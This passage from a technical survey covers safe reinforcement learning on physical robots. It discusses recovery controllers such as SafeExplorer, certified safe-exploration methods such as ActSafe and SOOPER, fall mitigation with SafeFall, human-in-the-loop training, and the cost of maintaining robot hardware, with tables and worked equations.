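If a robot may never tilt by more than 5 degrees, it can't learn a gait that needs 8, however long it trains. Daneshmand and colleagues measured a similar effect with SafeExplorer, in which a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. They normally start with a small region and widen it steadily during training, but they also ran the method with the region fixed at a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its full radius. The table gives averages over ten training runs for two simulated four-legged robots, Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1.

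| Radius of the safe region | Ant: reward | Ant: falls | Go1: reward | Go1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25% | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
| Fixed at 50% | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| Fixed at 75% | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| Fixed at 100% | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |
| Widened during training | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

With the smallest region, Ant fell only four times per run but learned almost nothing useful. Its reward of 990 was about what it would get for standing still, because it earns one point for each step it stays upright and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps. Widening the region raised its reward to well over twice that amount.

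The Go1 fell most often with the smallest region, so a tighter limit is not always safer. This is possibly because the recovery controller takes over more often when the region is small, and that controller occasionally fails too.

Fixing the region at half the full radius gave the Go1 about the same reward as widening it, with fewer than half as many falls. But an engineer would have to find that setting first, and training the Go1 once at each of the four fixed sizes would cause about 4,700 falls. The main benefit of widening the region on this robot is avoiding this search.

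### Proving new states safe

A robot can widen its own limits if it can measure how close it is to breaking them. Let $m$ be the safety margin it measures in one state, and suppose that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. At distance $r$, the margin is then at least $m - Lr$, so every state is safe within a radius of

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

With $m = 1$ and $L = 2$, the radius is 0.5. If the engineer is unsure of $L$ and assumes $L = 4$ to be careful, the radius shrinks to 0.25. The gripper in the earlier example extended its limit in the same way.

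The robot can move to the edge of the certified area, measure again and certify more. If the margin stays at 1, certifying a path 3 units long takes 6 measurements with $L = 2$ and 12 with $L = 4$. The difference grows quickly when more quantities can vary. Doubling $L$ halves the certified radius, so covering a surface takes about four times as many measurements, and covering the possible angles of 12 joints takes about 4,096 times as many.

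Progress also slows near a danger, where the margin is small. Suppose the margin actually falls by 1 per unit. With $L = 2$, each move covers half the remaining distance to the limit, and the margin drops below 0.1 after four moves. With $L = 4$, each move covers only a quarter of the remaining distance, so reaching the same margin takes nine moves. But if $L$ is too low, the robot can overshoot the limit, as the gripper would if the force rose faster than the engineer had assumed.

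Safe Bayesian optimisation, which Sui and colleagues described in 2015, applies this idea to the settings of a controller. The software fits a statistical model to the tests so far and tries only settings that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate. If a measured margin of 1 could be wrong by 0.2, the software can rely on only 0.8, and with $L = 2$ the certified radius falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Repeating the test reduces the error but uses a trial on a setting the robot has already tried.

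*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods have learned safely on real systems from very few samples. However, they are hard to scale beyond a few parameters, such as the gains of a simple controller, and a walking policy typically has thousands.

### Expanding a set of safe policies

ActSafe applies the same principle to whole policies. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe and may add a new policy $\pi$ if some safe policy $\pi'$ satisfies

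$$P(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

$d$ is the cost limit, $P(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of the safe policy $\pi'$ under any model that fits the data, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on the extra cost of switching to the new policy $\pi$. If the limit is 0.1 and the safe policy costs at most 0.04, the margin is 0.06. If more data lowers the 0.04 to 0.02, the margin grows to 0.08, and ActSafe can add policies that differ more from the safe one. ActSafe therefore explores where its model is least certain, even if that earns no reward.

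The ceiling $D$ is very conservative, because a small difference early in an episode can change everything that follows. For a hypothetical robot with 100 steps per episode, a cost of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and dynamics with $L = 1$, a margin of 0.06 allows only policies whose actions differ by less than a millionth at each step. As and colleagues say this version is difficult to implement. Their practical version drops the ceiling and requires each candidate policy to stay below the cost limit under every model that fits the data.

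They also prove how much exploration is enough. With high probability, the idealised ActSafe stays within the cost limit in every episode. After $n$ exploratory episodes, it finds a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can safely reach, provided that

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\,\beta_n^4} \ge \frac{(H+1)\,T^6 K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$H$ is the number of times the safe set has to expand, $T$ is the number of steps per episode, and $K$ combines constants such as the size of the noise and the number of quantities in the state. $\gamma_n$ measures how much information the data can provide, and $\beta_n$ sets the width of the model's error margins. Both can grow with $n$. If the robot needs nine expansions to reach a good policy, the bound requires at least ten times as many episodes as learning inside the original safe set. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the number of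 episodes, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by at least 64.

The proof assumes Gaussian noise, limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change, dynamics from a class of smooth functions with bounded complexity, and a safe starting policy. It gives an upper bound on the number of episodes needed, so a real robot may need far fewer. The guarantee covers only policies that ActSafe can reach through a series of safe ones, so a robot that can run safely but stumbles at every speed between walking and running may never learn to run.

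In simulation, ActSafe broke no safety limits while exploring two small tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, but it ended with less reward than two less cautious methods. In harder tasks with camera images, the learner first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. The ActSafe paper argues that a real robot could do this under supervision, but any damage in that period would still count towards cumulative damage. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limits much less than competing methods, but it still broke them sometimes.

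### Later methods that waste less experience

ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before it tries to earn reward, so it may perform badly for a long time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, try to avoid this with a method called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, for example from a simulator, and uses it as a fallback. At step $t$, the learner may take action $a_t$ only if

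$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. Ignoring the discount, suppose that the limit is 1 and the robot has already incurred 0.3. It may take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5, but not one with 0.8.

The learner practises mostly inside a model that it builds from the robot's data. A practice attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. Data from the cautious policy are still useful because they show how the robot responds to commands, whichever policy chose them.

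Wendl and colleagues prove that the method respects the cost limit in every episode with high probability, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's. They also bound its cumulative regret,

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big)$$

which adds up how much reward each episode's policy $\pi_n$ falls short of the best permitted policy $\pi^*$. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the policy it ends with, whereas this sum also counts poor performance along the way.

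Vignola and colleagues object that both methods tighten their constraints too much and that SOOPER's exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their own method, SBSRL, tests each policy on a sample of possible models and treats exploration as a constraint. The learner uses the policy with the highest expected reward if trying it would provide enough new information, and otherwise gives up reward to explore.

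The three methods come from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich. The table compares what their designers report or prove.

| Method | Violations while learning | Reward | How it uses experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, As and colleagues | none in the two small tasks, some in the camera tasks | lower than less cautious methods in the small tasks | warm-up in the camera tasks, then exploration before reward |
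| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | fewer than rival methods in simulation | higher than rival methods in simulation | explores and earns reward together, with much practice in a learned model |
| SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues | cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, in theory | close to the best after a finite number of episodes, in theory | explores only when the most rewarding policy would reveal too little |

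Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. also tested their methods on physical robots and report that the robots learned safely. Readers can't use the table to rank the three, because some entries are measurements and others are proofs.

### When another controller supplies the data

A recovery controller creates a different problem because it chooses some of the robot's actions. SafeExplorer is a modified version of PPO, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if attempts containing it earned a high reward. PPO is designed for attempts in which the policy it is improving chose every action.

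Suppose a robot starts to topple forward and its policy would lean further. The recovery controller makes the robot step back instead, so it stays up and later earns a high reward. If the software credits that reward to the policy's choice, the robot learns to lean further when it starts to topple.

Recording the controller's action as if the policy had chosen it can be worse. PPO's update depends on the ratio of an action's probabilities before and after each policy change, and this ratio can become enormous for actions the policy would hardly ever choose. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried two versions of this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, most runs ended with negative reward.

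Importance sampling, a common correction, weights each action by its probability under the learning policy divided by its probability under the controller that chose it. This doesn't work if the recovery controller always gives the same command in the same state, because there is then no spread of probabilities to divide by.

SafeExplorer avoids the division. The probability of a whole attempt $\tau$ is

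$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal R}\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal R}\pi^{\text{rec}}(a_t|s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the safe region, $\pi_\theta$ is the learning policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi^{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery controller and $P$ is the physics. Changing $\theta$ changes only the first product. The recovery controller therefore drops out of the gradient, which is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J^{\text{mix}}$ of policy and controller together:

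$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb E\left[\left(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal R}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

Daneshmand and colleagues call this a masked gradient. If the recovery controller is in charge for three steps of a ten-step attempt, the update changes the probabilities of only the other seven actions. It still uses the reward $r(\tau)$ from the whole attempt, so it reflects where the policy's actions led.

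The gradient is unbiased only for the policy and recovery controller together. The full algorithm also keeps PPO's usual approximations. The recovery controller stays available after training, and the Go1 policy still needs it. Without it, the Go1's reward fell by about 11 per cent.

### Results with SafeExplorer

The table compares total falls under SafeExplorer and standard PPO, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

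| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times |

Given the same training budget, SafeExplorer reached about the same final reward as PPO on HalfCheetah and a higher one on the other two (2,698 compared with 259 on Ant), so the interventions did not slow learning overall in these tests. Within 16 million steps, all ten SafeExplorer runs on the Go1 reached a preset reward of 4,500, compared with five of the ten PPO runs.

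The algorithms CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalise falls instead of using a recovery controller, did well only where falls were easy to avoid. On HalfCheetah, CPO averaged 17 falls and PPO-Lagrangian 9, but both earned almost 30 per cent less reward than SafeExplorer. On Ant, CPO fell about as often as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On the Go1, CPO averaged 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05.

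The masked gradient, which leaves recovery steps out of the policy update, does not by itself explain SafeExplorer's results. A version with only that change earned about half of SafeExplorer's reward on HalfCheetah and fell about 50,000 times on Ant. Recovery steps made up 27.6 per cent of the training steps on Ant. A version that credited recovery steps to the policy's own choices earned more than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and the Go1, but had 11 and 3.4 times as many falls, respectively. On Ant, it earned half the reward and had about five times as many falls.

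SafeExplorer adds two ways of learning from the recovery steps. It calculates the value of a takeover from what happened during the recovery instead of from the critic's estimate. It also trains the policy to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only those in successful recoveries.

### How constraints can speed learning up

This copying is the clearest evidence that an intervention can teach a robot something. It raised the average reward by 2,524 points on Ant and by 1,036 on the Go1, but barely changed it on HalfCheetah. Copying worked best when it left out failed recoveries. When a graded score replaced this simple rule, Ant earned less than a quarter of SafeExplorer's reward.

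A constraint can also reduce how much a robot has to search. Halving the permitted range of each of 12 joints leaves 1/4,096 of the possible postures. This helps if the remaining postures include a good solution. AutoSERL kept a physical arm close to a demonstrated path, which both narrowed the search and showed the arm what to do.

Avoiding falls also reduces the time spent resetting the robot. SafeExplorer and PPO each trained on Ant for the equivalent of about 111 hours of robot time. If resetting the robot took two minutes per fall, PPO's falls would add 1,253 hours and SafeExplorer's 29, bringing the totals on a physical robot of this kind to about 1,364 and 140 hours. These figures exclude the time spent training the recovery controller.

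### The price of the recovery controller

SafeExplorer needs a recovery controller before it starts, and a person has to design the safe region for each robot. Daneshmand and colleagues trained their controllers in simulation by starting each robot in awkward postures and rewarding it for staying up. This took between 3 and 10 million steps, or 38 to 63 per cent of the main training budget. It also caused many falls:

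| Simulated robot | Falls while training the recovery controller | Reduction compared with PPO, including these falls |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 168 | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

Several training runs can share one recovery controller. If $n$ runs use it, the reduction is

$$\frac{F_{\text{PPO}}}{F + F_{\text{rec}}/n}$$

where $F_{\text{PPO}}$ and $F$ are the falls per run with PPO and SafeExplorer, and $F_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of falls while training the recovery controller. With 40 runs, the figure for Ant rises from 2 to 29. A laboratory that trains a robot for many tasks would therefore gain much more than one that trains it for a single task. It could also train the recovery controller in simulation, where the falls do no physical damage, but the controller would then have to work on the real robot. Daneshmand and colleagues have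 not tested any part of the method on hardware.

A weak recovery controller can be worse than none. They showed this with Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly once it loses balance. To grade each controller, they collected 200 states in which the robot was about to fall and counted how often the controller saved it. They then used each controller in full training runs:

| Falls the controller prevented in the test | Falls during training | Reward |
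|---|---|---|
| No controller (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weaker controllers roughly tripled the number of falls and left the robot with almost no useful skill. With a small safe region, the robot used them constantly, and they often failed. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller this way before task training. Even the best controller reduced the robot's reward by a quarter, and the policy earned less than half as much again when the researchers switched the controller off.

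The shape of the safe region also mattered. The first version for Walker2D measured the robot's distance from a normal posture by adding height and tilt without scaling them properly. A robot that sank straight down could reach a distance of only about 0.55 before it counted as fallen. The region soon grew wider than that, so the robot could fall without leaving it. In 61 per cent of the falls with this version, the recovery controller never took over.

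## Protective equipment, supervision and repair

When a recovery controller takes over too late, the robot falls. The damage then depends on what it lands on, how sturdy it is, and whether something cuts the power in time. Engineers handle these factors outside the learning algorithm. Most of their measures lower the damage rate by making each mistake less harmful, without reducing the number of mistakes. All of them cost money, and human supervision is often the most expensive.

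### Padding, supports and springs

Padding protects a robot by letting it stop over a longer distance. If a robot of mass $m$ falls from height $h$ and stops within a distance $d$, the average force on it is roughly

$$F \approx \frac{mgh}{d}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 12 kg quadruped that drops 0.3 metres onto a floor that gives by 3 millimetres meets a force of about 11,800 newtons. Foam that compresses by 3 centimetres reduces this to about 1,180. Once the foam is fully compressed it protects no better than the floor beneath it, so a heavier robot needs a thicker layer. Soft ground also changes how the feet push off, and a gait learned on it may need adjusting for concrete.

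A harness or boom can prevent the fall itself, as Leo's boom did for sideways falls. But the learner will exploit any support it gets. If a robot earns reward for staying upright, it can learn to hang in the harness, so the experimenter has to leave the rope slack or withdraw the support as the robot improves. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), by Hu and colleagues, a robot arm supports a humanoid while it learns. Liu and colleagues object that such systems often need special hardware and complicated coordination between robots.

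Springs inside the robot help in the same way as foam. Suppose that a limb of mass $m$ hits something at speed $v$, and a spring of stiffness $k$ takes up all the energy. Then $\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 kx^2$, where $x$ is how far the spring compresses, and the peak force is

$$F = kx = v\sqrt{km}$$

A spring with a quarter of the stiffness halves the peak force. It also makes the limb slower to control, because the motor has to wind up the spring before the full force reaches the load.

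Software can imitate a spring, a technique roboticists call compliant control. The low gains on the Minitaur's joints are a simple example. A more careful version also limits how far the commanded position can be from the arm's actual position. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, the spring term can't push with more than 10 newtons, even if the policy outputs a position on the far side of the table. The simulated spring responds only as fast as the controller reads its sensors, whereas a metal spring gives way immediately.

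### An actuator that trained overnight

*Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to leave a learning robot unattended, relying on its safeguards. The robot, at Virginia Tech, was a single joint in which a series elastic actuator (a motor and gears in series with a spring) swung a pendulum with a 22.6 kg weight at the end. The policy set the motor current 100 times a second and had to produce a force that rose and fell smoothly with an amplitude of 50 newtons. Training took 21 hours, including 12 overnight with no operator present.

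The team relied on six safeguards:

| Safeguard | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning boundary | 14° either side of the bottom | pushes the pendulum back with a constant current, and learning continues |
| Emergency-stop limits | 20° either side, or 1,700 newtons | shut off all motor commands, and learning stops |
| Current monitor | 1.5 amps | limits what the power supply can deliver |
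| Emergency-stop switch | a person on site | disconnects the motor from its power supply |
| Video feed | a person elsewhere | lets that person watch the machine |
| Remote shut-off | a phone application | lets that person switch it off |

The learning boundary made it possible for the pendulum to learn overnight without supervision. An emergency stop protects the machine, but it also ends learning for the rest of the night. The boundary turned the pendulum back 6 degrees before the emergency limits, which kept ordinary mistakes from triggering a stop. The team had to choose the opposing current carefully, because a poor value would have made the pendulum oscillate rapidly at the boundary.

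All the automatic angle limits depended on one sensor, the joint's position encoder. If it slipped, the software would use the wrong position for the pendulum, and the learning boundary and the emergency limits would both shift with the error. Sambhus and colleagues saw no automatic solution. They wanted the phone application because a person would have to cut the power, recalibrate the encoder and start the learning again.

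The policy's average error on a slow test signal was 25 newtons lower after 21 hours than after the first 18 minutes. But the protection restricted what it could learn. The team capped the policy's commands at 0.75 amps and trained it only on slow signals, of at most about one cycle every three seconds, to keep the pendulum within safe angles and protect the ball screw that drives it.

Switching off the power was also always safe in this task, because an unpowered pendulum swings to the bottom and hangs there. A walking robot without power collapses, and an arm may drop what it is holding. For such machines, an emergency stop can prevent one kind of damage but cause another, so the designer has to decide what the robot should do just before the power goes off.

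### A reflex for servos

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues describe a robot they built to play Atari video games with a real joystick. A camera films the screen, and three servo motors push the stick and the fire button. They wanted the robot to run for weeks, and they got there by fixing one failure after another, with each repair exposing the next weak part.

First, screws worked loose, so they glued the threads. Then the plastic gears inside the servos wore out, and they bought servos with metal gears. A plastic part that joined a servo to the mechanism broke in one robot, so they replaced it with a metal one on all three servos. Once the robot was strong enough, the joystick wore out. This surprised them because people use the same joystick for long periods without trouble. They traced the wear to the servos' jerky movements.

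A servo of this kind calculates its effort from the error $e$, the distance between its target and its actual position:

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\dot e$$

The factory settings used only a large $K_P$, which makes the motor jerk toward every new target. The team lowered $K_P$, added a little damping through $K_D$ and set a large $K_I$, so that the motor's effort built up gradually. The joystick survived, but if something held the stick short of its target, the integral kept growing, the current rose sharply, and the servo entered a state that only a manual restart could clear.

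The team added a high-current reflex. A fast loop reads the current in each servo, and whenever it exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the software makes the servo's present position its new target and switches off the torque for one millisecond. An ordinary current limit would let the motor keep pressing at the maximum, but the reflex makes it stop pressing. After that, the team used the robot for weeks with the same joystick and saw no significant wear. In the main experiment, the robot learned six games in runs of five and a half hours each, about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

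No interventions in 145 hours is a good record, but by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as one every 48 hours. Javed and colleagues suggest adding such reflexes to other robots so that a learner can't damage them. The idea suits any motor that stalls against an obstacle. It doesn't protect against a fall, where the force comes from outside, and on a walking robot it could make a knee give way when the leg has to push.

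### Falling with less damage

A humanoid can't avoid every fall, but it can control how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two components to the walking controller of a Unitree G1. A small network checks 50 times a second whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a separate policy takes over to land the robot on its sturdy parts.

The team simulated 81,920 walks that ended in falls, caused by pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensors. They trained the detector on 65,536 of these and used the rest to check it. Labelling the recordings was hard because nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall. The team labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left the part in between out of the training. With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the detector gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average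 and raised a false alarm in 0.06 per cent of stable states. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds as falling increased the average warning to 0.70 seconds and the false alarm rate to 0.16 per cent.

At 50 checks a second, even a 0.06 per cent false-alarm rate would mean almost two false alarms a minute if they came at random. The test states came from heavily disturbed walks, so an undisturbed robot should raise fewer, and the physical G1 raised none when people pushed it gently. But a robot still learning to walk moves much like a trained robot that is being disturbed, so it may not see the same improvement.

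The landing policy learned from a penalty on contact forces, weighted by body part. A newton on the head or hands counts 1,000 times as much as one on the shins or shoulders, and 2,000 times as much as one on the torso or thighs. Other penalties cover forces inside the joints and torques beyond the motors' rating. The robot learned to draw in its legs so that its lower body lands first, to brace with its elbows and to turn its hands upwards. It also rotated its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

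The most striking results come from more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to a fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Falls that hit the head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues report that SafeFall reduces contact force by 68.3 per cent and torque by 78.4 per cent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls. A fairer comparison is with damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but don't hold a posture. The reductions against damping mode are 59 and 57 per cent.

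On the physical G1, SafeFall reduced the peak impulse over a tenth of a second, measured with motion-capture cameras, from 367.1 newton-seconds in damping mode to 286.1, or 22.1 per cent. The simulated reductions in peak force were larger, but impulse and peak force are different quantities. Impulse is force added up over time, and it equals the change in the robot's momentum. A robot that rolls spreads the same change over a longer time, which can cut the peak force steeply while the impulse changes much less. In simulation, too, SafeFall's peak impulse was only 18 per cent below that of damping mode.

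Neither result measures how many parts broke. In simulated falls, the peak torque on SafeFall's joints still averaged 2.47 times their rated torque, which the team considers safe because such motors can briefly withstand three to five times the rating. The system also works only on flat or nearly flat ground, while falls on stairs and from ledges do the most harm.

SafeFall protects a robot that can already walk. When the team tried a second walking controller with a different gait, the landing policy worked unchanged, but they had to retrain the fall detector because the movements before a fall looked different. A robot that is still learning constantly changes its gait, so a fixed detector might soon be out of date. If this problem can be solved, SafeFall could greatly benefit robots that are learning to walk, because it reduces the damage from each fall, and the simulated humanoids in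 STRIDE fell more than 400 times before they could walk.

### People as safety equipment

A person at the controls can recognise dangers that nobody wrote into the software. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a learning system that includes such a person. An operator watches a robot arm practise while holding a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. When the arm gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover, the operator pushes the knob, and the arm follows the operator's commands instead of the policy's. The operator can step in at any point in an attempt, as often as necessary.

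Training gives these corrections extra weight. One store of recordings holds 20 to 30 demonstrations, and another holds everything the robot has done. Corrections go into both stores, and each training batch takes half its examples from each. If the first store contains 3,000 steps and the second 30,000, each correction step will be sampled 11 times as often as a step generated by the policy.

The team trained single arms and pairs of arms on 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Eleven of the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training each, and the twelfth, fitting a timing belt onto pulleys, took 6 hours. Every final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, although for most tasks they had the same number of training attempts and corrections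 to learn from.

The corrections mattered most on the difficult tasks. When the team replaced them with 200 demonstrations recorded in advance, success fell to 48 per cent at inserting the memory card and to zero at fitting the dashboard. The robot still succeeded every time at flipping the object, a quick movement that a person could hardly correct in mid-air.

Too much help can also distort learning. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves. The critic's value estimates then become too high for situations in which the policy alone would have failed, because the operator's help led to success. The policy improves faster if the operator makes a brief, specific correction and lets the arm explore again.

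How well the operator protects the hardware is harder to judge, because the paper gives no count of collisions or broken parts. Its best evidence is that a computer started normally after the robot had installed its memory card, drive and cable. The team takes this as a sign that training had not harmed these delicate components.

A human operator also reacts slowly. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds in their game-playing robot, which they call comparable to human reaction time. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 8 centimetres in that time. An operator can therefore stop an arm that is drifting towards a shelf, but springs, padding and current limits have to protect against sudden impacts.

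The 12 tasks took almost 24 hours of training in total. Luo and colleagues report the share of time steps in which a person was in control, which fell to zero by the end of training in the tasks they plot. This share measures how much help the policy needs. The cost of wages depends instead on how many hours someone has to be ready to help, including hours in which they never intervene.

### Replacing the operator with geometry

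Liu and colleagues began work on AutoSERL, the system that guides an arm along a single recorded demonstration, by studying when people intervene in HIL-SERL training. They found three main occasions: the arm's movements shrink until it hovers around one spot, a faulty value estimate drives it steadily away from the object, or ordinary exploration takes it towards an obstacle. AutoSERL handles all three by limiting the arm's distance from the recorded path. If the arm is stuck against the object, the system frees it by replaying part of the demonstration.

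The next table gives the training time each system needed to succeed in all 50 test attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL, with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

In total, AutoSERL needed 154 minutes and HIL-SERL needed 237. The result depends on the skill of the people who made the corrections, so different operators might have closed or widened the gap. It still shows that robots can learn tasks like these quickly without continuous human attention.

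The rules have to work together. When the researchers kept the guidance but removed the routine for freeing a stuck arm, the results were worse than with no interventions, because the guidance could lead the arm into near-failures and leave it there. When they never switched the guidance off in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined because the policy had come to depend on the corrections. A person watching would probably notice both problems and change tactics, while the software keeps applying the same rule.

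AutoSERL also relies on a single recording of one way to do the task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can't teach recovery from many different kinds of failure. A human operator can work out how to free a plug wedged sideways even without having seen one before.

### What "autonomous" leaves out

Claims of autonomous learning usually mean that people no longer do one particular job. People still do other jobs, often before timing starts or after it stops. The table includes the Open Ant, a small four-legged robot. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports both its learning times and its repairs.

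| System | Reported record | Work that people still did or had to be ready to do |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic actuator (Sambhus and colleagues) | 12 hours with no operator present | recalibrate the encoder after a slip, restart after an emergency stop |
| Physical Atari (Javed and colleagues) | about 145 hours with no intervention | find and replace weak parts during development |
| AutoSERL (Liu and colleagues) | 8 to 45 minutes with no human corrections | record the demonstration, choose recovery points, judge whether each attempt succeeded |
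| Open Ant (Lupu and colleagues) | one interruption in five 80-minute trials with its simpler algorithm | replace a broken leg, arrange and untangle the cables |

Designers can avoid manual resets by choosing a suitable task. In Physical Atari, software restarts a lost game. Gravity returns the pendulum to the bottom. The Open Ant earns reward for moving in a given direction, and when it leaves a circle with a 30-centimetre radius, the software reverses that direction so that the robot turns back by itself. Tasks such as pouring water or stacking plates don't reset themselves, so someone has to clean up before the next attempt.

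A robot that learns better can also need more supervision. The stronger algorithm made the Open Ant move more, so the robot caught its legs in its own power and data cables more often. Each time, the experimenter paused the run, freed the robot and put it back in the circle.

Software could also replace the person who judges success in AutoSERL. Luo and colleagues train a network to recognise success from camera images, using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect. The network is usually more than 95 per cent accurate, and people collect extra examples where it errs. Whoever deploys the robot still has to collect new examples for each new task.

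### The maintenance burden

Repair is the part of supervision that comes after the damage. Its burden consists of parts, labour, lost time and relearning. For one breakdown, the cost is

$$B = p + w\,t_w + c\,(t_d + t_r)$$

where $p$ is the price of the part, $w$ the technician's hourly wage, $t_w$ the hours of work, $c$ the value of an hour of robot time, $t_d$ the hours the robot stands idle, and $t_r$ the hours it needs to regain its earlier performance. Dividing $B$ by $\tau$, the average operating time between breakdowns, gives the cost per hour of operation.

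Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, provide one of the few published figures for $\tau$. They designed two cheap robots for learning on hardware: D'Claw, a hand with three fingers and nine motors, and D'Kitty, a quadruped with twelve. Two laboratories kept approximate records for a year.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Motors bought | 150 | 40 |
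| Motors broken | 19 | 10 |
| Hours per broken motor | 474 | 500 |

Motors broke at about the same rate at both sites, roughly one per 500 operating hours. Site B lost a larger share of the motors it bought, 25 per cent against 13 per cent at site A, because it trained for about twice as many hours per motor. The records include the development period, and Ahn and colleagues say the finished robots are much more reliable. The records don't separate the hand from the quadruped, so we can't tell from them which kind of work is harder on motors.

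The average for both sites was one breakage per 483 hours of running. If the motors fail independently, each one breaks about once every 4,300 to 5,800 hours, depending on how many motors the robot has. A humanoid with 29 equally durable motors would then break one every 150 to 200 hours. This estimate is rough because a humanoid's motors carry far more weight, but it shows why robots with more parts need more maintenance even when each part is just as durable.

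Most routine maintenance consisted of tightening screws that repeated collisions had shaken loose. The researchers also counted how often joints came close to their position limits or exceeded set speeds or currents. This happened very often even with policies that solved the task of turning an object.

In an example with invented prices, a motor costs €250, labour €40 an hour and robot time €10 an hour. If replacing the motor takes an hour and relearning takes two, the cost of such a breakage, $B$, is €320, or about 66 cents per hour of operation. A supervisor at the same wage costs €40 an hour, some 60 times as much. It may therefore be cheaper to let small robots that can harm only themselves run unattended and break now and then. The conclusion changes if a failure destroys an expensive machine, starts a fire or harms a person.

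### A robot that breaks and mends quickly

Lupu and colleagues designed the Open Ant for researchers who normally work in simulation. It is a physical version, one-third the size, of the simulated Ant that Daneshmand and colleagues used in SafeExplorer. The body is 3D-printed, the motors are off-the-shelf, and assembly takes two to five hours without soldering. At a winter school in Malaysia, five teams with little robotics experience all got policies working on it within three days.

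The robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with each of two quite different learning algorithms. With the simpler one, it walked at only 2 to 4 centimetres per second. For the stronger one, the team cut the initial phase of purely random movements from 5,000 steps (ten minutes) to 2,000 (four minutes). Performance hardly changed, so the robot had apparently learned little from the other six minutes.

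Several parts of the Ant failed. Repeated impacts wore holes in the tips of the feet, which are now covered with printed rubbery socks. A hip cover broke under the stress of walking. Leg housings cracked as stress accumulated, and a leg shell broke after someone overloaded it by hand. The outer shell split where screws were too loose. Thread-locking glue, which had fixed the loose screws in Physical Atari, got into one of the Ant's motors when somebody used too much. Short drops in the supply voltage interrupted communication with the motors and stopped the early versions from running unattended.

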